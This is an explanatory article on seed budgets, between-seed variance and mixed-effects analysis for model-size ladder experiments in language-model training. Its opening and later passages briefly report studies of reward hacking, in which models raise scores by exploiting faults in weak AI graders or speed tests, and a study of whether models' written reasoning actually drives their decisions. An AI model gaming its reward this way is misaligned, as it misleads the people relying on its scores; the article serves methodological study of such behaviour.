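# Seed budgets and mixed-effects analysis for model-size ladder experiments

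## What a model-size ladder is and what its runs cost

A model-size ladder is a set of language models of increasing size that an experimenter trains with the same recipe to find out whether some behaviour changes with size. Size means the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. The recipe is everything other than size that the experimenter settles before training starts, including the data, learning algorithm, reward and number of steps. The experimenter then measures one behaviour on every trained model, such as the share of maths problems it solves or how often it admits that an answer failed, and checks whether the measurements rise or fall with model size.

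The term comes from research on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained "ladder" models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the test accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion. Most of the method's appeal is that the small models together used only about 1% of the compute of the two large ones. An older ladder, described by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) in *Pythia*, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and every model saw the same text in the same order. The learning rate still differed, falling from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest. Designers usually lower the rate as size increases because large networks train badly at rates that suit small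 ones. In practice, then, "the same recipe" means one rule for all sizes, and that rule can let settings such as the learning rate vary.

Safety researchers also use ladders to study problems such as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using rewards from a weak AI grader. They tracked the share of newly credited points that all three models in a stronger panel rejected. That share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, so no trend with size is visible. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hacking declines with size, though the rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters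 even with an improved reward. Whether a few sizes can support either conclusion depends on how much the measurements would change if the researchers trained the same models again.

### A ladder of reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a good example of the difficulty, because each run takes a lot of compute and repeated runs give different results. All runs at one size start from the same base checkpoint, which is the saved parameters of a pretrained model. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, and a program compares the final answers with the known solutions and gives each a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make answers with above-average reward more likely. The cycle repeats with new answers from the updated model.

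GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for all the answers drawn for the same problem. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) drew 16 answers to each of 48 problems per step in a set-up close to GRPO. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 (GRPO then divides both by the spread of the group's rewards). If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem in that step.

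For *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) built a ladder of this kind from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained all seven on maths problems using GRPO with the same settings, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured "test loss", the fraction of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. They trained every configuration three times.

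Each of those trainings is a run, meaning one complete training of one model under one seed. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so fixes the run's random choices. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), changing the seed changed the order of the problems and the random draws behind the sampled answers. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate elements on a computer screen, the seed also picked which 8,000 training prompts a run used, while the starting checkpoint stayed identical to the byte. Where training adds new weights to a model, the seed can also set their starting values, as it did for the small adapter matrices in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026).

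These small details matter because the model learns from its own answers. A lucky correct answer in an early step changes the parameters, which changes the next answers, so two runs that differ only in seed can drift apart. How far they drift has to be measured. The seed also doesn't determine everything. When Feng and colleagues repeated a run with the same seed and set-up, the results were bit-for-bit identical five times out of five. When they kept the seed but split each batch into pieces of a different size, which changes only the rounding of the arithmetic, training took a different course.

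*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* argues that concluding recipe B is worse than recipe A from one score each assumes that running A twice would give the same score. That assumption is just as bold when comparing a 4-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter model on a ladder.

Runs at several sizes do not always make a ladder. Feng and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the two smaller models on examples of reporting their failures, but for the largest they put an instruction to do so in the prompt instead. A difference between 7 and 32 billion could therefore come from the size or from the changed procedure, and they sensibly treat the 32-billion runs as a separate test.

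### Why size goes on a logarithmic axis

The sizes on a ladder usually grow by multiplication, and researchers plot them on a logarithmic axis, x = log2 N, where N is the parameter count, so increasing x by 1 doubles the size. Counting N in billions shifts every x by the same amount without changing the distances between models, so models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters sit at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. On an ordinary axis, the four smallest models of Tan and colleagues would crowd into the left tenth of the plot, and the 72-billion model would have a disproportionate influence on any fitted line. Pretraining loss also roughly follows a power law in N, so equal ratios of size are a more natural step than equal differences.

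The slope of a line on this axis, β, is the average change in the measured behaviour per doubling of the parameter count. The mean test losses that Tan and colleagues report for the Qwen2.5 base models fall from 0.942 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.436 at 72 billion. A least-squares line through all seven means falls by about 0.08 per doubling, which corresponds to roughly eight more solved problems in a hundred. The actual drop per doubling is uneven, at about 0.02 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, 0.12 between 3 and 7 billion, and 0.05 between 32 and 72 billion.

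The slope also depends on what counts as a parameter. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding parameters, which translate between words and the network's internal numbers and make up most of a very small model. Without them, their "70M" model has 19 million parameters and their "12B" model has 11.3 billion. The ladder spans 7.4 doublings by the models' names and 9.2 by the recommended count, so the same total change in behaviour gives a slope about a fifth smaller under the recommended count.

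### The cost of a run

Nearly every parameter takes part in the arithmetic for every token (word or piece of a word) that a model processes. The compute for a run is therefore close to

C = c × N × D,

where D is the number of tokens and c is a constant that depends on the recipe. In pretraining c is about 6 operations: 2 for the forward pass that makes a prediction and 4 for the backward pass that works out how to change the parameters. Reinforcement learning adds 2 for writing the answers in the first place. Many recipes also run a frozen copy of the starting model over every answer to keep the trained model from straying too far, which adds another 2. That makes 10 operations per parameter and sampled token, the figure in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), or 8 without the frozen copy. Tan and colleagues count 6. The disagreement matters for an electricity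 bill but hardly for the design of a ladder, since c is the same at every size and cancels when one compares a large model with a small one.

How a run's compute grows with N depends on how D changes with N. If every size trains on the same number of tokens, compute grows in proportion to N. Two Olmo 3 models, each pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, are consistent with this. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 234,475 GPU-hours (running time multiplied by the number of graphics processors used) for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,050,287 for the 32-billion one. The larger model has 4.6 times as many parameters and took 4.5 times as many GPU-hours.

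Equal token counts are harder to arrange in reinforcement learning, because the experimenter sets the number of problems and steps but the length of the answers depends on the model. The reasoning runs for the same two Olmo models took 9,760 and 95,900 GPU-hours, a ratio of 9.8. The larger model's run also processed 2.1 times as many tokens, and 2.1 times 4.6 is about 9.7, which accounts for nearly all of that ratio. With only two models, a match that close is partly luck. Anyone who budgets by N alone should check whether the larger models on the ladder write longer answers.

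Compute grows even faster with model size when the experimenter also has to pretrain the models and, as is common, trains larger models on more text. Bhagia and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter in their shortest runs (D = 20N), so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Their largest ladder model has 6.7 times the parameters of their smallest, and its shortest run takes 45 times as much compute as the smallest model's.

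Take a ladder of five sizes with one run at each, and let one unit be the cost of the run at 1 billion parameters:

| Parameters | x | Cost with equal tokens | Cost when tokens grow with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 billion | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 billion | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 billion | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 16 billion | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| All five | | 31 | 341 |

With equal tokens, the ladder uses 31 units, and the largest model accounts for 16 of them, just over half. When tokens grow with N, the largest model accounts for three quarters of the total. An experimenter who starts from published base checkpoints only needs to run the reinforcement learning and can mostly plan with the equal-token figures.

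The compute needed for one run varies widely with the recipe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports one GRPO run on a 3-billion-parameter model that took eight GPUs under six hours, or about 46 GPU-hours. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on a model of only 50 million parameters took them about 160 GPU-hours for 2,000 steps. Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 GPU-hours on single experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model and 100,000 on their longest run. When runs need this much compute, few people will train every model five times to check that the result holds.

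### Another size or another seed

In the three runs that Tan and colleagues made with the 7-billion base model, the mean test loss was 0.715 and the reported standard deviation was 0.0147. The standard deviation is the typical distance of single results from their mean. The standard error is the typical distance of an estimate, here the mean, from the true value. For the mean of n independent runs, the standard error equals the standard deviation divided by √n, which here gives 0.0147 / √3 = 0.0085. Making four times as many runs would halve the standard error.

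Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information left for judging the spread after the data have supplied the estimate. Estimating a mean from three runs leaves two, and fitting a line to five points on a ladder leaves three, because a line has both a height and a slope. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Its half-width is the standard error times a multiplier, which is 1.96 when there are very many degrees of freedom and 4.30 when there are two. The interval for the 7-billion model is 0.715 ± 0.037, more than twice as wide as the ± 0.017 that a multiplier of 1.96 would give. A p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least as steep as the observed one if the behaviour did not change with size. By convention, researchers call a trend statistically significant when the p-value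 is below 0.05.

Suppose the experimenter has used 31 units for one run at each of the five sizes and has 16 units left. That is enough for a second run at 16 billion parameters, a second run at each of the four smaller sizes with a unit to spare, or sixteen more runs at 1 billion. It is not enough for a sixth size at 32 billion, which would take more units than the whole existing ladder. A model of about 11 billion, halfway between 8 and 16 on the logarithmic axis, would fit the budget, and one of half a billion would take half a unit. Another seed makes the mean at an existing size more precise, while another size adds a point to the line and, if it lies beyond either end of the ladder, widens the range over which a slope can be detected. The better use of the next unit depends on how much runs at one size vary and how far the true means at the different sizes deviate from a straight line.

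## How much results vary between training seeds

Whether to use the next unit of compute on another seed depends first on the between-seed variance, σ², which is the variance of results among runs that differ only in seed, with the same size, base checkpoint and recipe. Its square root, σ, is the standard deviation across seeds and has the same units as the measurement. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the same definition under the name "seed variation".

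The "result" here is the score that the trained model would get if the experimenter could sample endless answers to every question on the test. The score that the experimenter actually sees is

y = m + e + r,

where m is the mean over all seeds at that size, e is how far this run's model departs from m, and r is the error in measuring the finished model. The variance of e is σ². The variance of r, written v below, has nothing to do with training, and more thorough testing makes it smaller.

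A seed controls several random choices, and an experimenter who varies only some of them measures only part of σ². *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times with identical settings. The starting values of the new weights and the order of the data contributed comparable amounts of variation.

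### Noise in measuring a finished model

Language models usually pick each token at random from a set of predicted probabilities, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluation noise is the variation in score from sampling answers repeatedly from one trained model. Some papers call it seed variance, which is easy to confuse with variance between training seeds. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports "across-seed" standard deviations of 1 to 3 points from five passes over the same 200 tasks. The models were not retrained between passes, so those figures don't measure σ.

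The noise can be large when a model works as an agent, taking many steps to finish a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the software bugs in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was used. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely token. Repeating the test reduces the noise, but slowly. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran every task three times and still had standard errors of up to 1.8 points on 100 tasks.

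A third kind of variation comes from the choice of test questions. Suppose the test has M questions, the model answers each one A times, and p is its chance of solving a given question. The variance of the evaluation noise is

v = (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × A).

The random choice of M questions adds another variance, equal to the variance of p across questions divided by M. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the evaluation noise. Khatri and colleagues test on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 answers to each. At a pass rate near 0.61, the evaluation noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points, while a different draw of 1,000 problems could move the score by about 1.5 points.

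Experimenters normally give every run the same questions. An easy set raises all the scores together, so most of the error from the choice of questions cancels when they compare runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports an error of ±3.4 points for the choice of 1,000 questions and a separate figure for retraining. Experimenters should not subtract the 3.4 from the spread among seeds, because runs that share questions also share most of that error. Some of it remains, since two equally good models may know different things and a particular test can favour one of them. To generalise beyond the test, experimenters should compare runs question by question and divide the variance of the differences by M, the number of questions, to get the error variance of the gap between two runs.

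Retraining a model and redrawing the test items can produce errors of similar size. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) scores text with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference on a 100-point scale. Retraining moved the score with a standard deviation of 0.62 to 0.97 points. Redrawing the test items gave a single run a 95% interval 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, or a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.5. An error bar based only on test items would therefore omit the larger source of uncertainty about the training recipe.

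### Subtracting the evaluation noise

With n runs at one size, the observed variance is

s² = (sum of squared distances from the mean score) / (n − 1).

Training and measurement errors are independent, so s² is on average σ² + v, and s² − v estimates σ². To get v directly, the experimenter evaluates each finished model several times and divides the variance among those passes by the number of passes that go into the reported score. The formula above gives v when only question-level results exist.

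*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 45.0, 42.1 and 38.3% for three training seeds of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the 2026 AIME, a maths contest with 30 problems, using eight answers per problem. The observed standard deviation, s, is 3.4 points, so s² is 11.3. About 30% of the problems had no correct answers in eight attempts and contribute almost no sampling noise. If the other 70% are equally hard, each has a solution rate near 0.6, and the variance from sampling answers, v, is about 7.0. Subtracting v from s² leaves 4.3 for the variance between seeds, σ², so σ is roughly 2 points instead of 3.4.

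The same three runs averaged 38.1, 39.2 and 37.1% over four contests. Here s² is 1.1 and a similar calculation puts v at about 1.6, so the estimate of σ² is negative. This can easily happen with few runs, and the usual practice is to report the estimate as zero. The true σ is surely above zero, but the test was too noisy to show it with three runs.

### Measured values

Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe, ScaleRL, three times on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to each run's progress and compared the pass rates at which the curves level off. These varied by at most ±0.015, which implies a standard deviation of no more than about 1.7 points. They rounded this variation to a margin of 0.02 for judging whether two recipes differ. That margin is rather lenient, because the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, where σ is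 the standard deviation of a single run. If σ is 1.5 points, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* has a stricter rule for its main comparisons. It requires a gap of about twice the standard deviation of the difference, which is 4.2 points if σ is 1.5.

Other recipes give quite different spreads. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used software called OXRL to compare training methods, including DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other, without sampling new answers during training. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22%. Two runs at 3 billion scored 16.45 and 12.43%. Li reports standard deviations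 of 0.61 and 2.01, calculated by dividing by n. Estimating σ requires dividing by n − 1, which gives 0.75 and 2.84.

The spread between seeds also depends on the training method, even when the model is the same. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares three ways of adapting a 0.8-billion-parameter model, with three seeds each. LoRA, which trains small added matrices, had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points on four tests. ART, which adjusts the pixels of an input image, had standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.1 points on the same tests and 7.4 on a fifth. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) found a spread of at most 1.2 points on any benchmark for Gemma 4 E2B, another small model.

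Two of the largest spreads come from larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4% for three seeds of a 35-billion-parameter model trained to reason in Greek. This 7.7-point range was larger than any data or recipe effect the project had measured from single runs. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) reports 97.3, 91.6 and 99.1% for three runs of a model that answers questions about videos of music. The final training loss was almost the same in all three runs, between 0.211 and 0.217, so it would not have revealed the weak run.

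The results in *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) are more worrying for safety researchers. Mendi and Bent used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model that decides when to speak in a group conversation, and tested whether its written reasoning influences the decision. They measured the share of decisions that changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and the share that changed when they replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. The "dependence gap" is the second share minus the first, and a positive gap suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. With a reward for correct decisions only, three seeds gave gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

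Each of those three gaps, including the negative one (p = 0.0015), is statistically significant in a test across conversations. The p-values imply that the test items contribute a standard error of about 0.02 per run. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.091, and removing the item error lowers it only to 0.089. Before training, the gap was +0.126. A researcher with one run could therefore have reported, with a significant p-value, either that the content of the reasoning still matters after this training or that the training has turned the gap negative. A second reward, meant to encourage faithful reasoning, gave gaps of +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Their mean is 0.056 higher, but that is only about one standard error when the runs are treated as the independent observations. Mendi and Bent rightly conclude that the run is the unit of inference.

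The table lists observed standard deviations in percentage points, before any subtraction of evaluation noise.

| Source and training | Parameters | Runs | Measure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, LoRA | 0.8 billion | 3 | Accuracy on four tests | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Li, a variant of GRPO | 1.5 billion | 3 | GSM8K | 0.57 |
| Li, DPO | 1.5 billion | 3 | GSM8K | 0.75 |
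| *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* | 1.7 billion | 3 | Average of four maths contests | 1.1 |
| *On-Policy Self-Training* | About 2 billion | 3 | Single benchmarks | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Li, DPO | 3 billion | 2 | GSM8K | 2.84 |
| Tan and colleagues, GRPO | 7 billion | 3 | Held-out maths problems | 1.5 |
| *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* | 7 billion | 3 | Questions about music videos | 3.9 |
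| Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL | 8 billion | 3 | Fitted final pass rate | At most 1.7 |
| Mendi and Bent, accuracy reward | 8 billion | 3 | Dependence gap | 9.1 |
| Mendi and Bent, faithfulness reward | 8 billion | 3 | Dependence gap | 2.4 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 35 billion | 3 | Greek reasoning test | 4.4 |

Within the same set of runs, the between-seed σ can be small for one behaviour and large for another. Across the 35-billion runs, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, while the median length of the reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words and nearly all of the reasoning was in Greek in every run. The share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore warns against borrowing a variance from another model or set of tasks.

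These differences affect how a ladder should be read. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained models to reason in fewer words. With one of their two methods, average accuracy changed by −4.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.1 at 4 billion and +6.4 at 8 billion. Whether chance could explain this apparent trend with size depends on σ. If σ is 1 point, the gap of 10.8 points between the smallest and largest model is more than seven times the standard deviation of such a gap, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If σ is 4.4, as in the Greek runs, the gap is only 1.7 times its standard deviation.

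### How poorly a few runs fix σ

Nearly every figure in the table comes from three runs, which are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Let s be the standard deviation estimated from n runs, and σ the true value. If results follow a normal distribution, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% confidence interval for σ therefore extends from s × √((n − 1)/b) to s × √((n − 1)/a), where a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution. For three runs, a is 0.0506 and b is 7.38, so the interval is from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate.

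| Runs at one size | Lower end, as a multiple of s | Upper end, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

For the Greek runs the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. For the two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters it is 1.3 to 91 points, which is practically uninformative on a scale that ends at 100. The upper end matters more for planning, because three runs can agree closely by chance even when the true σ is 4 points, and a budget based on a σ of 1 point would then be far too small.

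The sizes in a ladder can share one estimate of σ. With k sizes and n seeds at each, the experimenter estimates σ² by adding up the squared distances of all runs from the mean of their own size and dividing by k(n − 1). Five sizes with three seeds each give 10 degrees of freedom, and the interval for σ shrinks to between 0.70 and 1.75 times the estimate. Even two seeds at each of five sizes give 0.62 to 2.5, which is narrower than the interval from five runs at a single size. This pooling depends on σ being about the same at every size.

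### When different seeds give the same run

Li first obtained a standard deviation of exactly zero for several methods. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, for example, scored 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456. This happened because OXRL never passed a seed to PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples and defaults to seed 0. Methods that learn from a fixed set of examples start from pretrained weights and do no sampling, so data order was their only source of randomness, and the runs with all three seeds carried out the same computation, byte for byte.

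The fixed data order happened to give high scores, and using it in all three runs concealed this bias as well as the spread between seeds. After the repair, the three DPO runs all scored below 51.18%. The change was greater for SimPO, a relative of DPO, which had scored 43.44% every time and scored 36.85, 38.06 and 41.09% after the repair. The fault did not affect reinforcement learning in the same software, because it samples new answers during training. Its three seeds scored 57.47, 57.92 and 58.61%.

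The check needs only two short runs with different seeds, done before the full runs. The experimenter compares the order of the examples, the losses after a few steps and the saved weights. If all of them are identical, the seed is not affecting training. Two short runs with the same seed show how much randomness the seed doesn't control. The values must be compared for exact equality, since the music-video runs had nearly equal losses and very different accuracies. In other people's results, accuracies that agree to two decimals across seeds on a test with over a thousand questions are more likely to come from a fault than from a very stable recipe.

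### Whether the variance falls with size

The rows in the table of measured values differ in method, task and test as well as model size, so the apparent increase in spread down the table doesn't show that spread grows with size. Only comparisons within one study can help show whether it does, and few of them have enough runs.

Li suggests that the instability of DPO may depend on scale, because the spread between seeds was larger at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. But the comparison uses only two runs at one size and three at the other, and the ratio between the two standard deviations has a p-value of about 0.06. Accuracy at 3 billion was also unusually low because of answer formatting, which makes the two sizes hard to compare. Li's separate five-seed sweep at 1.5 billion parameters gives DPO a standard deviation of 2.27 points, close to the 2.84 at 3 billion. In that sweep,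 12 of the 20 methods still ended with identical losses for all five seeds, yet every method shows some spread in accuracy, so part of that spread may not come from training. The same fault explains the standard deviations of 0.0 at 7 billion parameters, where Li did not repeat the runs after the repair. Neither the rise in variance at 3 billion nor the drop to zero at 7 billion is therefore evidence that variance depends on model size.

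In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) studied a form of reward hacking by training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs and varying how strictly the reward tested for speed. Stricter tests produced fewer programs that were too slow but more that were wrong. This trade-off persisted across seeds at both sizes, which is good evidence that the effect is larger than the seed noise but doesn't show that the noise is the same at both sizes. The two sizes also start from different model families, so a difference in spread could come from size or family.

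The best design for testing whether seed variance depends on model size comes from pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds to each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size. Training mostly followed the same course across sizes and seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. Ten runs per size can reveal a change in σ, the standard deviation across seeds, if it is about twice as large at one size as at another. With three runs per size, the observed ratio has to exceed 6 to be significant at the usual level, so most studies of larger models could miss even a fourfold change. But the PolyPythias models are tiny by current standards, and learning to predict text is a steadier process than learning from a model's own sampled answers. The results therefore make a strong general dependence on size less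 likely for small-scale pretraining, but provide little evidence about reinforcement learning at 7 or 32 billion parameters.

Measuring accuracy in percentages can also make σ appear to fall with model size, because larger models are usually more accurate. Suppose retraining shifts a model's odds of solving a problem by the same factor at every size. The resulting change in accuracy, p, is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. The standard deviation in percentage points would then be almost three times smaller for the better model, even though its training was no more stable. Comparing log-odds instead of percentages removes most of this effect.

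The studies are consistent with a σ anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 points for accuracy after fine-tuning, and they don't support a general rule that larger models vary less, or more, than smaller ones. An experimenter should therefore not assume that σ measured on the smallest model holds for the largest. Two or three seeds at the largest size are worth running to check the shared estimate, and the analysis can allow unequal variances if the sizes differ.

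### Results that fall into two clusters

A standard deviation describes runs well when most of them lie near the mean, but on some tasks the results across seeds form two clusters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied such tasks in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), including one that tests whether a small model trained on short problems can handle longer ones. Some runs learn to do this, while others with the same model size do not. The researchers argue that a sudden jump in ability as models grow can come from a gradual change in the share of runs that land in the better cluster.

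The Greek runs look a little like two clusters, with two scores near 76 and one near 69. Most of the loss was in logic problems, where the score fell from about 55 to 36. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change. A change in one behaviour can thus produce a large drop in the average. Three runs can't establish that there are two clusters, and a normal distribution with a σ of 4 or 5 would produce such scores fairly often. Complete failures are easier to recognise. Training broke down (diverged) in one of the Nepali runs, and ART had one failed seed on a 2-billion-parameter model.

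Suppose good runs score 76, bad runs score 68, and a third of all runs are bad. The mean is 73.3 and the standard deviation is 3.8, but no run scores near the mean. Three runs will all be good 30% of the time, and the experimenter will then report almost no variation. If only one run in ten is bad, all three will be good 73% of the time. The chi-square interval doesn't account for this, because it assumes normally distributed scores. Even after ten good runs in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of bad runs is 26%.

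On a ladder, the share of bad runs may change with size while the two typical scores stay at 68 and 76. If that share falls in equal steps from 80% at the smallest of five sizes to 20% at the largest, the mean rises smoothly by 1.2 points per doubling. Someone with one run per size might instead see 68, 68, 76, 68, 76 and mistake the first 76 for a threshold at that size. The spread between runs is largest in the middle of the ladder, where good and bad runs are equally common. Experimenters should therefore publish the score of every run. When the scores form clearly separate clusters, the share of runs in each cluster is a better quantity to track across sizes than the mean.

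## Variation between sizes that extra seeds cannot average out

With enough seeds, an experimenter can measure the mean score at one size very precisely, but that mean need not lie on the trend line. Write m_i for the mean over all seeds at size i, and x_i for that size on the logarithmic axis. Then

m_i = α + βx_i + u_i,

where α is the height of the line at x = 0, β is the slope and u_i is the size-level deviation, meaning the distance of the true mean from the line. The variance of u across sizes is τ². Leaving evaluation noise aside, the average of n runs at one size scatters around the line with variance τ² + σ²/n, and only the second term shrinks as n grows. If σ and τ are both 2 points, the standard deviation of that average is 2.8 points with one seed, 2.3 with three and 2.1 with ten. No number of seeds brings it below 2.

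### Where the deviation comes from

A published model family usually has one base checkpoint per size, and pretraining results depend on the seed, just as later training results do. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight pretraining runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between runs, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights differed. If a developer pretrains only one model at that size, the effect of its pretraining seed carries over to every run trained from the published checkpoint.

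The draw can affect some behaviours more than others. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds and trained small classifiers on top of each copy to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy varied little between copies (62.6 ± 1.2%), but the correlation between the models' gender bias and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Stable accuracy across checkpoints is therefore poor evidence that a safety-relevant behaviour is stable too.

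Models in a family can also differ systematically in how they were trained. A developer may pretrain the small models on fewer tokens, distill them from a larger one, or post-train each size differently. An experimenter who compares the downloaded checkpoints is then varying any such differences along with parameter count.

The learning rate is one source of variation between sizes that the experimenter controls. If the best rate changes with size, a single fixed rate will suit some sizes better than others, and every seed at a poorly suited size will do worse. *LayerRoPE* (2026), a study of network architecture, tried eight peak rates on its smallest models and narrower sets on three larger sizes, then fitted a line to predict the best rate from the parameter count. A little of the mismatch remained after this tuning, because the researchers could choose only rates that differed by factors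 of two, and rounding moved some predicted rates by up to about 30%.

### The dip at 3 billion parameters

Li's OXRL experiments show how large a size-level deviation can be. After DPO training, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 34.0, 49.1, 14.4 and 83.9% on GSM8K. A least-squares line fitted to the four scores against log model size passes through about 51% at 3 billion, 36 points above the measured score. The two seeds at that size differ by only 4 points. Running a hundred more seeds would estimate the mean near 14% more precisely but would not close the gap.

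Most of the gap comes from answer format. Strict matching gives credit only for a correct answer in the prescribed form, while flexible extraction looks for the number elsewhere in the text. The table shows both scores as percentages, from runs Li made before repairing the seeds.

| Parameters | Training | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Supervised | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| 1.5 billion | DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 |
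| 3 billion | None | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3 billion | Supervised | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3 billion | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 7 billion | Supervised | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7 billion | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |

Under flexible extraction, the drop for DPO between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters shrinks from 35 points to 7. At 3 billion, supervised training (on worked solutions) raised the strict score by 7 points but lowered the flexible one by 19. Li describes supervised training as partly curing the format problem because the gap between the two scores halved, but most of the narrowing came from the fall in the flexible score.

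Besides format, the test prompt and training method also changed along this ladder. Li gave the 0.5-billion model no worked examples in the test prompt, and gave the 1.5- and 7-billion models eight. The 7-billion runs used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes adjusted all the weights. The learning rate was the same at every size. Li checked LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but this is only partly reassuring because bad formatting lowered all the strict scores at that size.

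Li also attributes the 68-point rise in the DPO score from 3 to 7 billion parameters, with LoRA at both sizes, to model scale. But the untrained models differ by 65 points on the strict score, and the untrained 3-billion model loses 52 points to formatting. The comparison therefore reflects how one checkpoint formats its answers much more than the effect of doubling model size. Scoring every answer both with and without the format requirement would have taken almost no extra effort and would have removed more of the deviation than any number of extra runs.

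### Pretraining seeds and later-training seeds

An ordinary ladder has only one checkpoint per size, so it can't show how much of the variation comes from the checkpoint and how much from later training. Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) measured this in *GSLM2* for a system that learns language from recorded speech. An encoder learns to turn sound into a sequence of discrete units, and a 90-million-parameter language model then learns to predict those units.

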